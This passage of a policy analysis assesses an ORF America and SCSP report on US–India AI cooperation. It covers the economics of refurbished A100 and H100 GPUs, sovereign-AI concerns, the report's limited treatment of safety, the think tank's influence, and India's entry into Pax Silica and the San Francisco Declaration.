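Recommendation B5 proposes that American firms sell India refurbished GPUs that are three to five years old, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, once these are no longer profitable to run in the United States. India would use them for small language models in fields such as education and agriculture. The institutes argue that the most advanced chips are "unaffordable and inaccessible" for some of India's needs.

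Older chips use more electricity for the same work. The table compares the A100 and H100 with the B300, which NVIDIA sells now. The A100 figures come from its data sheet, NVIDIA (2021), and the others from NVIDIA's H100 page, its page on current systems and its technical comparison of chip generations. Speed is in teraFLOPS (trillions of calculations a second) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. NVIDIA's headline speeds for the H100 and B300 rely on a shortcut that skips zeros, so the table halves them. The last two columns show what each chip needs to do the work an H100 does in one hour, assuming electricity costs 8 rupees per kilowatt-hour.

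| Chip | Speed (teraFLOPS) | Maximum power | Speed per watt | Energy for the same work | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 400 W | 0.78 | 1.27 kWh | ₹10.2 |
| H100 | 990 | 700 W | 1.41 | 0.70 kWh | ₹5.6 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 1,400 W | 1.61 | 0.62 kWh | ₹4.9 |

For the same work, the A100 needs about twice as much electricity as the B300, while the H100 needs only about 14% more. These figures assume peak speeds at full power and exclude the rest of the server and the cooling. Even if those doubled the bill, the A100's electricity would cost only about 9 rupees more than the H100's. The lowest bids to supply H100s to the IndiaAI Mission are around 140 rupees an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

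An A100 takes just over three hours to do the work an H100 does in one, so it would be better value at any price below about 44 rupees an hour. Refurbishers might be able to charge that little, because electricity would cost only 3 to 6 rupees an hour. The A100's extra power consumption matters more where a data centre can't get a bigger power supply, since A100s would then do about half as much work as B300s on the same connection.

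Old chips may run small models more efficiently than the table suggests. When a model writes an answer for a single user, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and the A100 can move about 5.1 gigabytes a second per watt, compared with 4.8 for the H100 and 5.7 for the B300. The B300 has a larger advantage with large models. It can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which gives it nearly seven times the A100's best calculation speed per watt, and NVIDIA cites benchmarks in which systems built on the B300's design do up to 50 times as much work per megawatt as the H100's generation. The benchmark figure is a vendor's best case, but it supports the institutes' decision to propose old GPUs for small models.

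The claim that India cannot afford or obtain advanced chips is weaker. In its first round of bidding, the IndiaAI Mission lined up suppliers for 18,693 GPUs. Of these, 12,896 were H100s, one of the chips that B5 would import second-hand. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) reports that the total was over 38,000 by August 2026, and that start-ups and researchers could rent the GPUs for about 65 rupees an hour. If that price covers H100s, a used A100 would have to cost less than about 20 rupees an hour to compete. The government is buying computing time on another 10,000 GPUs. Yet a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake", and the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad.

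The Mission's own figures also suggest that some GPUs are idle. By August the Mission had approved 9.3 million hours of GPU time for 237 projects, the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running day and night, 38,000 GPUs would provide those hours in about ten days. The comparison is rough because suppliers may not have installed all the GPUs and the hours may exclude the largest model-building projects.

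Companies outside the scheme, by contrast, can struggle to get GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani, chief operating officer of the payments firm Juspay, was waiting three to six months for them, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). The investor Rahul Agarwalla said in the same article that start-ups can usually afford compute in their first year but struggle to get it. Another investor, Ashish Taneja, said that a few months' delay hurts a team far more than having a generation-old chip.

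Taneja's remark is a better argument for B5 than the institutes' own. Used chips would help Indian firms if they arrived sooner than new ones, but at present they might not. Jaishankar and Bean report that Indian import approvals can take four or five months and that duties and uncertainty affect refurbished semiconductors in particular. The most useful part of B5 may therefore be its call for an Indian working group to write import rules for used GPUs. Supply could still be a problem, since American owners have less reason to part with old chips while new ones are scarce.

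### The case for sovereign AI

The report is based on the idea that the two countries have complementary strengths. The United States has the leading models, the chip designs and the capital, while India has engineers, data, a huge market and experience running digital services for a whole population. After the Delhi meeting, SCSP concluded that India should "complement America's AI infrastructure stack instead of replicating it".

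Supporters of sovereign AI want a country to control the models, data and computers it depends on. They can accept the institutes' list of strengths and still object to the bargain, because the US can withdraw its contribution more easily than India can. The US government can block chip exports or access to models by decree, as it did with Mythos and Fable. India cannot recall data that has already trained an American model, and would need years to replace a foreign system that its public services relied on.

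The Indian government has acted on this concern. It has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and 8 for small language models. The commentator Ratna writes in *India, AI and America’s new 'Global South' strategy* that officials at the AI Impact Summit emphasised sovereignty more than shared values. The Compact report, by contrast, returns repeatedly to democratic values. India has also not settled what it will contribute. Vinay Kwatra, its ambassador in Washington, told technology executives in September 2026 that the authorities still had to consider whether Indian data should be available to train models worldwide (IANS, 2026).

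A related problem is strategic autonomy, India's long-standing wish to stay free of binding alliances. The institutes want the US and Indian armed forces to test AI together for command, targeting and electronic warfare, and they present much of the partnership as a contest with China. India has a border dispute with China but also wants workable relations with it. SCSP concedes that India might not join a military response to Chinese aggression in the South China Sea. It also reports that, after months of friction over tariffs, the first message its team heard in Delhi was that "a degree of trust had been broken".

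The institutes argue that cooperation would strengthen both countries' autonomy by filling the gaps in each. Rama Elluru, an SCSP adviser and co-author, said in Lokmat Times' *US, India should forge AI tech compact* (2026) that India would not be a "junior partner" and that the aim was not to create dependency. Jaishankar and Bean later added that even the United States is not truly sovereign in AI, because it relies on other countries for chip manufacturing, talent and data.

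Their point about the United States is correct, and also counts against any plan for complete Indian self-sufficiency. The IndiaAI Mission's GPUs come from American firms such as NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, so Indian models still depend on American hardware. But mutual dependence can be very unequal, and India would need some protection against a sudden cut-off. In the Compact report, B2 mentions commitments on access to chipmaking equipment, but no recommendation would oblige Washington to keep AI chips or models available during a dispute.

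Open-weight models could have provided part of that protection, because anyone can run them on their own machines and the developer cannot take them back once they are downloaded. In ORF America's summary of the Delhi meeting, India's infrastructure needs included ways to deploy such models, but the final report does not mention them. A mix seems more promising than either extreme, with American models where they are clearly better and Indian or open-weight models for services that must keep running. ORF America has at least kept the subject open. In June 2026 it hosted a discussion on "balancing AI sovereignty considerations", according to its *Private Roundtable*.

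### Safety and "anti-AI narratives"

The Compact report treats AI safety mostly as a matter of standards, testing and cybersecurity. Its strongest passage on safety is in D1, which would have the Standards Council consider common ways to test and certify the safety of AI systems, including models with both civilian and military uses. A2 would help the two countries warn each other about AI-enabled cyberattacks, and would have governments, companies and universities agree on a research agenda for AI security.

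The institutes do not discuss the particular risks of frontier models (the most capable AI systems), such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. They also do not name either country's AI safety institute. This omission is odd because the American one is part of NIST, which would sit on the Standards Council, and because Raj Shekhar had proposed in the fellows' volume five months earlier that the two safety institutes run joint tests. The question of which models are safe enough to export belongs in the institutes' plan, since they want to spread American and Indian AI systems through much of the developing world. However, a report about trade and investment need not cover every danger, and the council could take up this work later.

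Both governments' preference for light regulation probably explains some of this. Elluru told Lokmat Times that both sides want to let innovation flourish first and then see which safeguards they need. That order is reasonable for some applications, such as crop forecasting, where an error does limited harm and a developer can correct it. Waiting is riskier for systems whose first serious failure could do great harm.

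D4 treats public worries about AI as a communication problem. The two labour ministries would run a campaign about AI's role in jobs and the safety of "narrow AI" (systems built for a single task), and would promote the idea that AI adds to human intelligence. The institutes say this "actively counters anti-AI narratives". Some of the content would be useful, such as information about retraining and how organisations manage risks. But the campaign would measure public sentiment before and after, so its organisers could count it a success if people simply came to like AI more. Reassurance about narrow systems also would not address concerns about the general-purpose models that the report's other proposals would help to spread.

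## Influence and place among Washington think tanks

ORF America has good access to officials in Washington and New Delhi and a modest presence in the press, but there is little public evidence that it has changed what either government does. Access and press attention do not by themselves show influence, since officials speak at many events without taking the hosts' advice and journalists quote experts whom no official has consulted.

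### Access to officials

The best sign of ORF America's access to Indian officials is still the New Delhi dialogue of November 2025, which MeitY's top civil servant attended and the IndiaAI Mission officially recognised. On the American side, Bethany Morrison, a deputy assistant secretary of state, spoke at a forum on US–India AI cooperation in Washington on 8 May 2026. ORF America organised the forum with SCSP, the Motwani Jadeja Foundation and the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum (USISPF), a business group, according to ORF America's *The U.S.-India AI and Emerging Technology Forum* (2026). Morrison urged both countries to avoid depending on adversarial nations, ThePrint reported in *Must avoid dependencies on adversarial nations in AI* (2026).

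In January 2026 ORF America, SCSP and the Indian embassy held a discussion at the US Senate about AI cooperation and the coming summit. ORF America's *U.S.-India Strategic Cooperation on AI* names the embassy's deputy chief of mission, Namgya Khampa, as the keynote speaker. LatestLY reported that the embassy also credited the Senate AI Caucus as an organiser.

ORF America's closest working ties with governments may be in cybersecurity, its older subject. Government bodies have helped to run meetings with it in this field, which takes more commitment than sending an official to give a speech. According to ORF America, the Dutch and Montenegrin foreign ministries held a two-day meeting with it in Podgorica in September 2026. Singapore's cyber agency was a partner in two online meetings in May and June of that year.

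Other organisations have similar access. New India Abroad reported that USISPF was an official partner of the AI Impact Summit, in collaboration with MeitY. Carnegie India held its own Track 1.5 meeting seven months before the New Delhi dialogue.

### Visibility

Jaishankar has testified to the House subcommittee on South and Central Asia. An invitation to testify shows that someone in Congress thought him worth hearing, though members often don't follow witnesses' advice.

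Journalists seem to seek out ORF America's staff more for trade and foreign policy than for AI. The 2025 appearances that ORF America lists include Jaishankar on tariffs and visas for skilled workers, the economist Anit Mukherjee on tariffs, and Lindsey Ford on India's foreign policy under Trump. The Compact report did get some coverage in India, where an article by the news agency IANS ran in Free Press Journal's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) the day after publication. The article mainly summarised the report's argument and proposals, so it shows that the report reached Indian readers, but not that anyone outside the two institutes had assessed it.

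ORF America's October 2026 survey with the Chicago Council on Global Affairs may prove more useful to other researchers because it contains new data. India's favourability score among Americans rose from 47 in 2025 to 51 in 2026. More Democrats than Republicans supported expanding strategic technology cooperation with India. This is awkward for ORF America, which currently has to persuade a Republican administration.

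### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica, its initiative to secure AI supply chains, on 12 December 2025. The first partners were Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India joined on 20 February 2026 at a signing ceremony during the AI Impact Summit. Digital India's *India Joins Pax Silica at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes the signing as a milestone in cooperation with the United States.

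The two governments also issued a joint statement on a US–India AI Opportunity Partnership. They promised regulation that helps companies test and expand AI products quickly, and said they would explore joint research under Pax Silica, according to the extracts in Kerala Kaumudi.

The US–India statement came ten days after the Compact report, but it was probably not written with only India in mind. South Asian Herald (2026) reported that 35 countries signed a similar statement at a Pax Silica summit in June 2026. The Indian version calls for an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The later text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, calls for one that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". The similar wording suggests that Washington was offering many partners much the same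 terms.

After a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called India "an extraordinary opportunity" and said the two countries were trying to "build that AI stack together", according to INDIA New England News' *US Calls India an 'Extraordinary Opportunity' for AI Cooperation* (2026). He added that the frontier models were "clearly American", but that partner countries could develop leading companies in other parts of the stack. The Compact report would make the commerce secretary co-chair of its AI Coalition, but Lutnick did not mention a joint body in his reported remarks.

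India signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The ten countries agreed to work together to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind advanced AI, and to use a common framework to decide which are sensitive. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) explains that sensitive technologies include software, materials and know-how whose theft could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. The infrastructure includes energy, communications and ports.

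India received no specific benefit in return. MakhanaMornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026), an article on a small Indian business site, notes that the declaration contains no investment, no contracts and no automatic access to controlled technology. The declaration also does not name China, which probably made it easier for India to sign. New working groups would do the practical work, and the organisers proposed five areas for them: innovation policy, adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience.

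### Three recommendations compared with government action

The table sets three of the Compact report's main proposals beside the nearest official measures.

| Proposal | Nearest official measure | Was it planned before the report? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Coalition (A1) | No equivalent body. The US National Champions Initiative adds partner countries' AI companies to American export packages | Partly: it belongs to an export programme ordered in July 2025 |
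| Infrastructure programme (B1) | The American AI Exports Program and a promised US–India roadmap for AI infrastructure | Yes: both date from 2025 |
| Standards Council (D1) | No equivalent body. A US initiative will develop standards for AI agents | Unclear: NIST announced its initiative a week after the report |

The infrastructure programme matches government policy most closely, and the governments moved first. Trump's order of July 2025 told federal agencies to speed up exports of the whole American AI stack, from chips and servers to models and applications, according to the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS 2026). Chaudhuri and Mohanty note that Trump and Modi had already promised the roadmap under TRUST by the end of 2025. In June 2026 Jaishankar and Bean still described it as a commitment to develop a roadmap, which suggests that the governments had missed the deadline.

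In the foreword to the Compact report, SCSP and ORF America cite TRUST and the American export plans as national efforts that the United States and India should align. B1 is best understood as advice on carrying out an existing policy with India as a partner.

The AI Coalition and the Standards Council were more original, and neither exists in the form the institutes proposed. The Coalition would let both governments and their companies choose applications jointly, whereas the National Champions Initiative would bring Indian companies into packages assembled by the US Commerce Department. A Pax Silica working group on adoption could take over some of the Coalition's work, but it would serve ten countries. The NIST initiative on AI agents is American and gives the Bureau of Indian Standards no role.

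The main announcements have given the report no official credit. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes both the National Champions Initiative and the NIST project but does not mention the report.

The most direct claim of influence comes from Rohan Sharma, who wrote in an essay for ORF America that the report is "being used as a reference point" in US–India AI working groups and Track 1.5 dialogues. Sharma is a US delegate to an international committee on AI standards and may know this first-hand, but the essay cites no document, and the Track 1.5 dialogues could include ORF America's own. Sharma also calls on the two countries to create a Standards Council.

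### Why timing proves little

Recommendation B3, for example, is for the US Export–Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation to help finance AI infrastructure. Ten days after the report appeared, the White House announced new AI financing programmes at both agencies. The timing is weak evidence of the report's influence, because the programmes are meant for partner countries in general and the agencies could hardly have designed them in ten days.

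The publication date is also an imperfect test. Participants in New Delhi discussed draft recommendations in November 2025, so officials could have picked up ideas three months before the report came out. But officials could just as easily have supplied the ideas, since they attended both meetings and two of them are named as contributors to the report. A report written with officials' help will naturally resemble what their governments later do.

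Several other organisations gave the US and Indian governments similar advice, and some claim credit for the results. Atul Keshap (2026), who heads the US-India Business Council, wrote that the US Chamber of Commerce "helped launch" US–India AI cooperation by hosting talks in 2023 that led to TRUST. Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of influence, because words like "compact" are common in diplomacy. A commentary from ISAS, for example, described India's entry into Pax Silica and the AI partnership as "a new technological compact".

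Adoption of an unusual proposal would be better evidence of influence. The best candidate is B5, the plan to sell India used American GPUs. An increase in GPU sales would not be enough, because the two governments had already promised one in the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), four days before the report. But if the Indian prime minister's office set up a working group on chips that are three to five years old, that would be hard to explain without the report. It would be even stronger evidence if an official said they had changed a plan because of the dialogue.

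ORF America may also have influence that isn't publicly visible. On 12 June 2026 it held a private roundtable with officials and companies on how to put a US–India "tech corridor" into practice. An official who changed a briefing paper after such a meeting would have no reason to say so. The lack of public credit is therefore only weak evidence against influence, but it doesn't support a claim of influence either.

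### Doubts about the agenda itself

Supporters of sovereign AI object that India would come to rely on systems that Washington could withdraw. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered at the AI Impact Summit that real AI sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology" for a country's own people, and that countries can build on American technology while keeping sensitive data at home.

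Kratsios's reply covers control over data but not over the models themselves, a gap that the block on Mythos and Fable exposed four months later. Sharma also recognises the difficulty, and argues that joint projects must reconcile India's reliance on American technology with its wish to reduce that reliance over time. Sharma's answer is better than Kratsios's, but it would require American companies to help India become less dependent on them.

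### Other institutes on the same ground

Four better-known institutes work on similar questions, and all of them belong to or are organisations much larger than ORF America:

- **Carnegie India** is the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment. It holds the Global Technology Summit with India's foreign ministry and publishes detailed research on Indian technology policy.
- **The Wadhwani AI Center** is part of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It covers AI policy in general, including export controls on chips.
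- **The Center for a New American Security (CNAS)** approaches AI mainly through defence and competition with China.
- **The Hudson Institute** is a conservative think tank that covers US–India technology ties as part of its work on foreign policy.

Carnegie India is ORF America's closest competitor, and its research covers more of the downsides of AI. In April 2026 Nidhi Singh and colleagues published a collection on the summit with chapters on AI safety, inclusion, India's compute strategy and the resources that data centres consume. The Compact report contains little about this resource use, although several of its proposals would help companies build more data centres.

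CSIS largely treats AI and India as separate subjects, since Rick Rossow's chair on India and emerging Asian economies is outside the Wadhwani center. ORF America combines the two, but with very few people. Bean is both its technology fellow and its editor.

The Hudson Institute can offer senior American officials a platform. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, spoke there on 29 January 2026, three weeks before India joined the initiative. Hudson says its series on US–India relations receives money from the Motwani Jadeja Family Foundation, and the Motwani Jadeja Foundation helped organise ORF America's forum in May 2026. The institutes also share speakers. According to Hudson, a May 2025 panel on technology ties included Ford and Bean from ORF America and Lisa Curtis from CNAS. Agreement among these institutes is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if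 they worked separately.

ORF America's main advantage is its link to ORF in New Delhi. Carnegie also has a centre there, but US–India relations are ORF America's central purpose, while CSIS, CNAS and Hudson treat India as one subject among many.

ORF America does not do technical AI research such as testing models or measuring their capabilities. It can draw on outside expertise for some subjects. In July 2026, for example, it held a closed discussion with the RAND Corporation, a much larger research organisation, on wartime attacks against data centres in the Gulf. AI is also only one of the subjects it covers. Of the more than 25 events it lists between mid-May and mid-November 2026, only about five were mainly about AI, fewer than were about energy and climate.
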